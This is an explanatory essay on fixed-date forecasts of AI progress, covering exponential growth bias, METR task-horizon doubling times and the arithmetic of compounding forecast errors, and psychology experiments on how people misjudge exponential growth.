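# One-, three- and five-year forecasts of AI progress: the criticisms and the alternatives

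## What one-, three- and five-year AI forecasts are, and what critics say is wrong with them

A fixed-increment forecast is a set of predictions for preset distances into the future. For AI, these forecasts usually look one, three and five years ahead and give a single value for each. Suppose the head of a software department asks an adviser what AI will be able to do at those three points. The adviser says that the best system today can finish a programming job that takes a skilled person one working day. In one year it will manage a two-day job, in three years a four-day job and in five years a six-day job. The department head plans hiring around those three numbers.

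Public forecasts about AI often predict a particular development by a particular date. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) recalls three for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of all software code by December. In the speaker's judgement, none of this had happened two weeks into 2026. Other forecasts are less precise about the date. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* summarises a discussion in which Amodei said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.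 AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Defenders of dated forecasts point out that people plan budgets, laws and careers around particular years, so somebody has to give estimates for those years. They add that other people can score a claim only if it has a date.

### The vocabulary

Each of the adviser's answers, such as "a four-day job in three years", is a *point projection*, meaning one value for one date, with no range. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is for, which is five years for the answer about six-day jobs.

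The adviser's figures rise by one day's work each year, which makes a straight line on a graph. In *exponential growth*, a quantity is instead multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) gives the example of the early internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. It grew by a factor of four both times, but the general public noticed only the later growth. The *doubling time* is the time such a quantity takes to double, which is one year in this example. An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, starts out exponentially, passes an inflection point and levels off. The share of households with a telephone has to follow something like an S-curve because it cannot pass 100 per cent.

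An *interval* is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The adviser could have said that there was an 80 per cent chance of the three-year figure falling between two and twenty days. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and is normally one of a set. In one, a chip shortage might stall progress at three-day jobs; in another, AI might begin to speed up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a year-by-year scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". He told the interviewer in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that each year was his best guess at a plausible continuation, and that he had never been confident of every event in it. A series of point projections can look much the same as a scenario, but the two differ in what the writer claims for them.

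### Two ways of measuring progress

AI progress has no natural unit, so forecasters have to choose how to measure it. Much of the evidence on these forecasts uses one of two measures.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the *task horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. The adviser's "one-day job" is a task horizon of one working day for a human. The model may need only minutes, and at the 50 per cent rate it still fails half the tasks of that length. Task horizon is easily confused with speed, but a fast model may still have a short task horizon. When CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in December 2025 for his predictions for 2026, he said that the length of task AI could do doubled about every seven months. Fortune (2025) explained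 this partly as a gain in speed, with AI doing in minutes a coding job that used to take an hour.

A *percentage benchmark* is a fixed set of problems, scored by the share that a model solves. Because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, they have to flatten near the top even if models keep improving. The task horizon has no such ceiling. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and directed and fact-checked by human researchers. A benchmark may therefore stop measuring progress before the end of a five-year projection of its scores.

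### Kurzweil's linear view and Amara's law

The complaint that people forecast technology along the wrong curve dates back to at least January 2001, when Kurzweil published an essay contrasting the "intuitive linear" view of progress with what he called the historical exponential view. He argued that people make this error because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line and recent experience dominates memory, so even sophisticated commentators assume the current pace will continue for the next ten or a hundred years. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate, roughly two hundred times the one hundred years that a linear forecast gives. That figure depends on treating progress in general as a single measurable quantity, which is much harder to defend than a count of internet nodes. In *Kurzweil's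 Law*, a public talk, Kurzweil (2005) advised studying the last twenty years to judge the next ten.

Amara's law is the observation that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Roy Amara was for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, and nobody seems to know exactly when he first said it. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, prints a note from Amara's colleague Paul Saffo, who supposes that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Saffo adds that Amara did not name the law and thought of it as a rule of thumb. The name was in use by June 2001, when Richard Dalton of the Institute corrected a newsletter that had credited the idea to Saffo. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, passed on Dalton's email, in which Dalton concedes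 that people at the Institute disagreed about the wording. Kurzweil's essay, published a few months earlier, makes the same point without mentioning Amara.

Writers who accept the law explain it differently. Kurzweil blames the short-run error on details that forecasters leave out and the long-run error on their neglect of exponential growth. The Digitopoly column *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the early disappointment to friction from procurement, compatibility checks, training and users' settled habits. MP3 compression worked from the start, but the music business lacked the licences and payment systems it needed. The large effects came over the next two decades, as many firms, each responding to its own circumstances, built what became streaming. If Kurzweil is right, forecasters can correct the long-run error by accounting for exponential growth. According to the column, however, the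 eventual effects of large language models cannot be forecast, because they depend on reorganisations that nobody has designed yet.

The law also leaves open where the short run ends, which matters for forecasts of one to five years. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation over the first ten years, too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. He offers a few historical cases and no measurements. If he is right and the ten years start now, all three of the department head's dates fall in the period when people expect too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports the reverse for the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of geopolitical events) expected slower progress than occurred, as did AI experts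 to a lesser degree. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. The two claims can both be true, because Amara's law concerns a technology's effect on the world and Todd is writing about AI's capabilities, which can improve faster than expected while office work changes little.

### Four criticisms

Critics of one-, three- and five-year forecasts make four separate complaints, often in the same breath:

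1. People read equal steps in time as equal steps in progress.
2. A small error in the growth rate compounds.
3. A single number hides the spread of possible outcomes.
4. The growth law may itself change, in either direction.

A forecaster can answer one of these criticisms and still face the others. For example, replacing the straight line with an exponential, as Kurzweil advises, answers the complaint about equal steps but raises the objection that exponential growth ends.

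Kurzweil made the complaint about equal steps. Psychologists call the habit behind such forecasts exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line. If task horizons double every year, the adviser's two days for year one is correct, but the six days for year five should have been thirty-two. Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a related point about benchmarks. Current systems would do very badly on a good test of robotics or remote office work, so a straight line through their scores might put success decades or even centuries away. Erdil thinks this is plainly unreasonable, given how often benchmark scores have failed to rise in a straight line.

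Anyone who draws an exponential still has to choose its doubling time. Over five years, a doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 32, and a doubling every two years multiplies it by less than six. The history of computing gives some reason to worry that the doubling time will change. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, recalled in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted for fifty years while its doubling time stretched from one year to more than two. Kurzweil, who plotted computing speed per dollar for 49 machines, found the doubling time shrinking, from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. The two series measure different things, but a forecaster who had fixed on the early rate would have been far too high with Brooks's and far too low with Kurzweil's.

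Sarma and colleagues object to single-number forecasts. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 date had moved by thirteen years since the previous survey, and changing how a question is framed can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. A planner given only "2047" would know none of this, or whether the date was a median (the date with even odds of AGI before or after it) or the most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two alternative endings, and seven months later added a note to prevent misunderstandings. At publication, 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI,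 but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

Critics disagree about which way the growth law might change. Brooks thinks it is a mistake to extrapolate exponentials at all, which he calls "exponentialism". He used to show sponsors how the storage in an iPod costing $400 or less had grown from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that pace the 2017 model would have had 160,000 gigabytes. The top iPhone that year had 256, because there was no economic reason to keep doubling storage once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. Physical limits can end a trend just as abruptly. Brooks was writing before today's language models, and some of his claims in the same essay about the limits of AI have dated badly, but the iPod figures do not depend on them. Kurzweil agrees that any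 one method exhausts its potential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over and keep computing power growing exponentially. They disagree about whether a successor can be relied on to arrive in time, and Brooks replies that no law governs how often breakthroughs in AI occur.

Erdil worries that extrapolation produces forecasts that are too low. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do at the time. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster who extended its entries would have missed most of what mattered by 2025. Erdil has the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. He considers the estimate reasonable for better versions of existing language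 models, but far too low for systems that can do things no current system can. Sarma and colleagues suggest that using AI to carry out AI research could cause sudden acceleration, and they consider this the indicator most worth watching for rapid gains.

When a forecast based on a trend turns out wrong, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the rate of progress or the rate later changed. In March 2025 Todd published figures for what would happen by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and he now thinks those figures were too slow. He may have measured the trend wrongly, or it may have steepened afterwards. Erdil has reservations about trend-fitting but thinks it is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence.

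## The arithmetic of equal time steps under exponential growth

Simple arithmetic shows how far off a forecast will be if it treats exponential growth as linear or uses the wrong doubling time. A quantity that doubles every D days doubles t/D times in t days, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D). With a doubling time of 207 days, it doubles 365/207, or about 1.76, times in a year and grows by a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4.

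The calculations here start from a task horizon of one hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives that figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Later models have much longer horizons, but starting from one hour keeps the arithmetic simple because the horizon in hours then equals the growth factor.

### Adding the same amount or multiplying by the same factor

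Suppose the horizon rose from 1 hour to 3.4 hours over the past year. One forecaster adds 2.4 hours for each future year, while another multiplies the horizon by 3.4 each year.

| Years from now | Adding 2.4 hours a year | Multiplying by 3.4 a year | Shortfall of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 hours | 11.6 hours | 2-fold |
| 3 | 10.6 hours | 134 hours | 13-fold |
| 5 | 15.4 hours | 1,545 hours | 100-fold |

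Both methods fit the past year perfectly, and another year of data might not show which is better. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, as large as the gap between the two forecasts at one year. By year five, the forecaster who adds expects AI to manage jobs that take about two working days, while the one who multiplies expects jobs that take more than nine working months. A good one-year forecast is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work for year five.

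A longer record makes it easier to choose between an exponential and a straight line. METR says on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the exponential fitted the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better.

### Choosing the doubling time

METR has published several doubling times, which vary with the models and tasks used. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran a dozen leading models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence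 interval of 166 to 240.

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Models released since 2023 now gave a doubling time of 131 days, and those released since 2024 gave 89. The whole series since 2019, with the old estimates kept for the earliest models, still gave about 196 days. Starting from one hour, the three rates that differ most lead to these horizons:

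| Doubling time | Models behind it | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | 3.4 hours | 39 hours | 450 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 6.9 hours | 328 hours | 15,600 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17 hours | 5,050 hours | 1.5 million hours |

The highest figure is 5 times the lowest after one year, 129 times after three and about 3,300 times after five. The five-year figures are equivalent to less than three months, nearly eight years and more than 700 years of one person's work. The straight line was off by a factor of 100 after five years, so a forecaster who follows Kurzweil's advice and draws an exponential can still make a larger error by choosing the wrong one of METR's growth rates.

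The largest of these numbers probably doesn't mean anything. METR's tasks are all self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. METR therefore concludes that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none at all.

Part of the difference between the rates comes from the tasks, not from any change in AI. With the older set of tasks, METR had found doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR also used measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. This would affect the 89-day figure most, because only the newest models get as far as the long tasks.

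Newer estimates of the doubling time fall within or close to the table's range. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new evidence. For the plot before that update, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, or about 122 days.

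Even a small error in the rate matters by year five. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which is a small change for such noisy data. But if the true doubling time were about 10 per cent shorter, at 118 days instead of 131, the one-year figure would rise only from 6.9 to 8.5 hours, while the five-year figure would rise from 15,600 to about 45,000 hours.

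One year of real results also does little to settle which rate is right. In February 2026, a year after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the model's horizon at just under 12 hours, between the one-year figures for the 131-day and 89-day rates. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, very close to the 131-day figure. Almost all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

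### Asking when instead of how much

The same formula can be rearranged to give the time the horizon takes to reach a chosen length. Growing by a factor of K takes D × log₂K, where log₂K is the number of doublings. Kwa and colleagues use 167 hours as a working month, and going from 1 hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings. That is 4.2 years if each doubling takes 207 days, 2.7 years at 131 days, and 1.8 years at 89 days.

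A two-and-a-half-year disagreement about when AI will reach a milestone sounds far more manageable than a 3,300-fold disagreement about how much it will be able to do by a fixed date, but both come from the same three doubling times. The wait for a milestone is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10 per cent error in the doubling time causes a 10 per cent error in the wait, or about three months if the doubling time is 131 days. The longest wait is always 2.3 times the shortest, however distant the milestone. In a forecast for a fixed date, the doubling time is part of the exponent, so the ratio between the highest and lowest forecasts grows without limit as the date moves further away.

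An error in the starting level, unlike an error in the rate, does not compound. If today's horizon is a tenth of the published one, every later forecast will be ten times too high. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so it delays the milestone by 0.8 years at the 89-day rate, 1.2 years at 131 days and 1.9 years at 207. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, argues that METR's horizons at 80 per cent success are too long by roughly this factor, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. It finds that the correction moves the timelines by no more than about a year. That agrees with the delays calculated here for the recent rates of 89 and 131 days, but the delay at the 207-day rate is nearly twice as long.

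For the same reason, the exact choice of milestone has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from one working month to two adds one doubling time, which is between three and seven months.

Kwa and colleagues repeatedly altered their own data at random and recalculated the date on which a model would reach 167 hours. The middle 80 per cent of these dates spanned only about two years, centred on mid-2029. That range does not account for future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say are the source of most of their uncertainty.

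Forecast dates spread out again if the growth rate can change. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, one parameter controls how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder. According to METR, changing that parameter can move the arrival of an AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for setting it.

Asking "when" doesn't help everyone either. A department head planning hiring for year three still needs to know whether AI will be doing 39-hour jobs or 5,050-hour jobs by then.

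### Percentage scores and odds

The growth formula doesn't work for benchmarks scored as percentages, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent. A score that doubled every year from 4 per cent would reach 128 per cent after five years. A straight line stays below 100 per cent for a while, but it treats a two-point gain near the bottom of the scale as the same achievement as a two-point gain in the middle.

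*Odds* give a fairer comparison. They are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 20 per cent of problems has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes the odds from 0.020 to 0.042, a factor of 2.04. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes them from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. Measured this way, the two improvements are about the same size, though one is two percentage points and the other ten. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent also roughly doubles the odds.

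Suppose a benchmark score went from 2 to 4 per cent last year. Adding two points a year gives 6, 10 and 14 per cent after one, three and five more years. Multiplying the odds by 2.04 a year gives 8, 26 and 60 per cent. The forecasts differ by only 2 points after one year but by 46 after five, when they describe very different systems.

In its statistical model, METR assumes that an AI model with a task horizon of h has odds of (h/t)^β of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t. When h equals t, the odds are 1, which is a 50 per cent chance. The exponent β sets how sharply the odds fall as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent. If they are four times shorter, β is 1, and each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task.

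With β at 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 8, or an 11 per cent chance, of completing an eight-hour task. Over six successive doublings of the horizon, its score on eight-hour tasks rises to 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89 per cent. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore produces an S-curve in the score.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own in real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, at 23 and 22. But the odds of completion rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, so by this measure the agents improved more on the longer tasks.

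### Limits of the arithmetic

These sums assume a constant doubling time, and there is evidence for change in both directions. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed in June 2025. Evidence for faster growth comes from METR's study of Anthropic's internal work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If task horizons with a 207-day doubling time also began growing 1.9 times as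 fast after the first year, they would reach about 37,000 hours at year five instead of 450.

A time horizon three times as long is not the same as three times the capability. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, treat the two as equivalent when they convert a seven-month doubling into AI that becomes more than three times as capable each year and over 1,000 times as capable within six, although their multiplication is right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models METR tested crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023,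 at about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. This may have made the doubling times since 2023 look shorter than they would on a scale on which every doubling was equally hard.

METR points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. Some tasks are not worth giving to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

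In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that were two to four hours long, seven months after METR's March post had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on its benchmark at nearly twelve hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as proof that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and he says the gap is widening. Part of his evidence for the widening is OpenAI's figures, which cover only June to October, a short period for judging a growth rate. The gap itself is harder to dismiss, and a department head who assumed METR's twelve-hour figure applied to their own office's work would have expected that capability too early.

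## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. Psychologists have been testing how well people understand it since the 1970s, though hardly ever with AI as the subject.

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition, from tables and graphs of rising pollution. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) summarize the result in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, writing that people took account of only a small part of the exponent. A quantity that doubles ten times grows 1,024-fold, but someone who uses half the exponent in effect counts five doublings and expects 32-fold growth. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did considerably better with falling series, although only about a quarter of those shown the series as numbers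 extrapolated correctly. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that giving people a longer record did not help.

In 2009 the economists Stango and Zinman gave exponential growth bias its usual definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted by Berg, Lungu and colleagues in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, 2022). This doesn't quite match the experiments of the 1970s, in which Wagenaar and Timmers could describe their subjects' answers well by assuming a constant growth factor that was too small, which still gives a curve rather than a straight line.

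Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe competing models of how people judge exponential growth. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, people's estimates grow exponentially, but with an exponent that is only a fraction of its true size. In Levy and Tasoff's later model, people's estimates are a weighted average of the true exponential and a straight line. The models imply different answers to how much worse a five-year forecast should be than a one-year forecast. Suppose a task horizon of one hour grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, to about 450 hours in year five. Someone who uses half the exponent expects 1.8 hours in year one and 21 hours in year five, so their estimate is too low by a factor of less than 2 in year one and more than 20 in year five. Someone who gives equal weight to the exponential and the straight line gets year one exactly right and expects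 about 230 hours in year five, and their estimate never falls below half the true figure, however long the forecast.

### Guessing coronavirus cases

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were rising fast. The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, they guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7 per cent.

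The participants were estimating the recent past, so their answers depended on what they had seen in the news as well as on their grasp of growth. Someone who didn't know the figures and gave similar guesses for all five days would have produced much the same pattern. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which also suggests that information affected the answers.

In the second experiment, one group first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that cases were doubling every three days. This group's guesses were closer to the true curve but still too low. Because the warning included the doubling time, the experiment can't show whether the guesses improved because of the caution or the doubling time.

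The third experiment is the closest to a real forecast. All participants saw the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. One group first had to write down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of participants who estimated only day 15. Each step covered one doubling, so participants only had to double the number five times.

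Most earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed. Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the pandemic was so frightening and so constantly in the news that people were more receptive to an explanation.

### Growth rates, doubling times and waiting times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested the wording of the question. On 25 and 26 March 2020 they presented an imaginary outbreak of 974 cases to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In a fast version, cases grew by 26 per cent a day, or doubled every three days, and reached about a million on day 30. In a slow version, they grew by 9 per cent a day, or doubled every eight days, and reached about 13,000 on day 30 and a million on day 80.

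Each student saw one of four wordings. The wording gave the growth as either a daily rate or a doubling time, and the question was either how many cases there would be in 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked the students not to use calculators.

| Growth given as | Question | Underestimated fast growth | Median, fast | Underestimated slow growth | Median, slow |
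|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | How many cases? | 90% | 15,000 | 65% | 5,000 |
| Doubling time | How many cases? | 67% | 256,000 | 41% | 15,000 |
| Daily rate | How long? | 42% | 30 days | 54% | 90 days |
| Doubling time | How long? | 21% | 30 days | 28% | 80 days |

The median answer for the fast outbreak was too low by a factor of 67 among participants given the daily rate, and by a factor of about four among those given the doubling time. The straight-line growth in the definition fits the daily-rate group's median fairly well. Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day gives about 8,600 after 30 days, much nearer to the median answer of 15,000 than to the correct answer of a million.

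When students were asked about time instead of the number of cases, their median answer for the fast outbreak was exactly right. Luck may have helped, because "about a month" is an easy guess, but the median answer among students given the doubling time was also right for the slow outbreak, at 80 days. Even when the median was right, many people's answers were too high or too low. When students were given a daily rate and growth was slow, asking about time was not clearly better than asking about cases.

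Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Among the students who estimated cases, 83 per cent of those given the daily rate and 91 per cent of those given the doubling time believed that most other participants had answered too low, but most of the students who believed this had also answered too low.

Schonger and Sele also asked the students how many cases a country would avoid in 30 days if it slowed the outbreak from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 when growth was given as a daily rate and 82,000 when it was given as a doubling time. In their 2021 paper, they examine this question further using the same data from the 227 students who estimated cases, so it is not an independent confirmation. A student's answer should equal the difference between that student's own estimates for the fast and slow outbreaks, even if both estimates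 are wrong. Among students who were asked about avoided cases before estimating the two outbreaks, each extra case in that difference added only 0.37 cases to the answer with daily rates and 0.14 with doubling times. Among students who estimated the two outbreaks first, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81.

Much of the argument about AI concerns changes in the growth rate, such as a chip shortage that lengthens the doubling time or automated research that shortens it. If the result applies to AI, people will underestimate how much such a change matters unless they first work out the outcome of each growth rate.

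### Graphs

Exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and curved on an ordinary linear one. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by about 31 per cent a day, the average prediction was close to correct on a logarithmic scale and too low on a linear one. At 36 to 38 per cent a day, the logarithmic scale lost most of its advantage. Predictions were then worst on linear graphs whose axis ran to 10,000 cases, which made the early growth look almost flat.

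In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues found that students read a graph much less accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. They showed 95 students in Vilnius, about half in foreign languages and half in computer science, a graph of imaginary daily cases in three countries. Some saw it on a linear scale and others on a logarithmic one. When asked for the number of cases on a particular day, 86 per cent answered correctly with the linear scale and 42 per cent with the logarithmic. Many of those who answered incorrectly took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale to be 500, when it is about 300.

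The result was the opposite for predictions. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96 per cent of the students were right with the logarithmic scale and 60 per cent with the linear scale. They also estimated the number of cases on day 10, for which the correct answer was 640. The language students averaged 282 and the computer scientists 414 with the linear scale. Both groups guessed too high with the logarithmic scale.

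A two-slide lesson raised the averages on the linear scale to 406 and 615. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without a lesson, so part of the gain may have come from a second, more careful look at the same graph. Before the lesson, the computer scientists were more confident than the language students but did no better.

### Presenting one-, three- and five-year forecasts

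The fast Swiss outbreak lasted days, but it involved about as much compounding as a five-year AI forecast. It doubled ten times, and a task horizon that doubles every 207 days does so 8.8 times in five years. The slow outbreak doubled fewer than four times. Among people given a daily growth rate, the median answer was too low by a factor of 67 for the fast outbreak but only 2.6 for the slow one. On this evidence, people who extrapolate AI progress by intuition should do tolerably well on one-year forecasts and very badly on five-year ones.

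A fixed-increment forecast also gives the amount reached by a set date, which is the form that misled people most. If the adviser tells the department head that task horizons are growing by 240 per cent a year, the department head faces the same difficulty as the Swiss students who were given a daily rate. "Doubling about every seven months" gives the same information and should lead to a much smaller error. "About four years until AI can do a job that takes a person a month" should be even easier to understand.

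If the department head does need an amount for year three, Lammers and colleagues' third experiment suggests working it out one doubling at a time. A one-hour horizon becomes two hours after seven months, four after fourteen, and 32 after a little under three years. Forecasts for preset dates skip these steps. The horizon doubles 3.5 times between year three and year five if each doubling takes 207 days, and 5.6 times if each takes 131 days, so the reader has to make the largest jump where intuition is weakest.

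Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works for the outbreaks they describe and for savings accounts, but not for growth as fast as METR's trends. For growth of 240 per cent a year, it gives a doubling time of about 110 days, but the true figure is 207 days.

A graph of task horizons needs a logarithmic scale to show readers where the trend is heading, and plenty of labels to help them read it correctly. On that scale, the point halfway between the marks for one hour and ten hours is about three hours, not five and a half. The better formats can also lead people to overestimate, as they did for students who saw logarithmic graphs and for the median student who was given a doubling time for the slow outbreak.

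### Do the results apply to AI?

Nearly all these participants were students or members of the public who knew, or could see, that the growth was exponential and only had to judge how far it would go. A forecaster who fits a trend to METR's data uses a computer and won't make the Swiss students' mistake. That forecaster may struggle to choose the doubling time, or to decide whether the growth is exponential at all. Ge and colleagues dispute that it is. The bias is more likely to affect people who form a view of AI without calculating, including those who read someone else's one-year forecast and estimate the later years themselves.

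The few experiments that concern AI give mixed results. For his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 213 Americans on Mechanical Turk in September 2017 when computers would be able to do various tasks. Computers had already done four of these, including beating a professional poker player, but the median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. Meikle takes this as a sign of exponential growth bias, but people who had missed the news about poker would have given the same answers.

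In Meikle's second study, the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did, the opposite of what the theory predicts if the public underestimates exponential progress. He asked 388 members of the public about one of two milestones each. Their median year for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions was 2040, while AI experts in an earlier survey had given 2045. For a computer able to pass as human in an hour's typed conversation, the public gave 2030 and the experts 2040. The experts had answered four to eight years earlier, so the two groups had different evidence, but the results don't suggest that the public was slower to expect progress.

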